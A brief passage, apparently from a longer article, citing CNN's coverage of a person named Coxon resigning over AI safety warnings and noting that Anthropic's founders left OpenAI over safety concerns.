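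CNN covered Coxon's resignation that month in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, who pointed out that such warnings weren't new. Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns.
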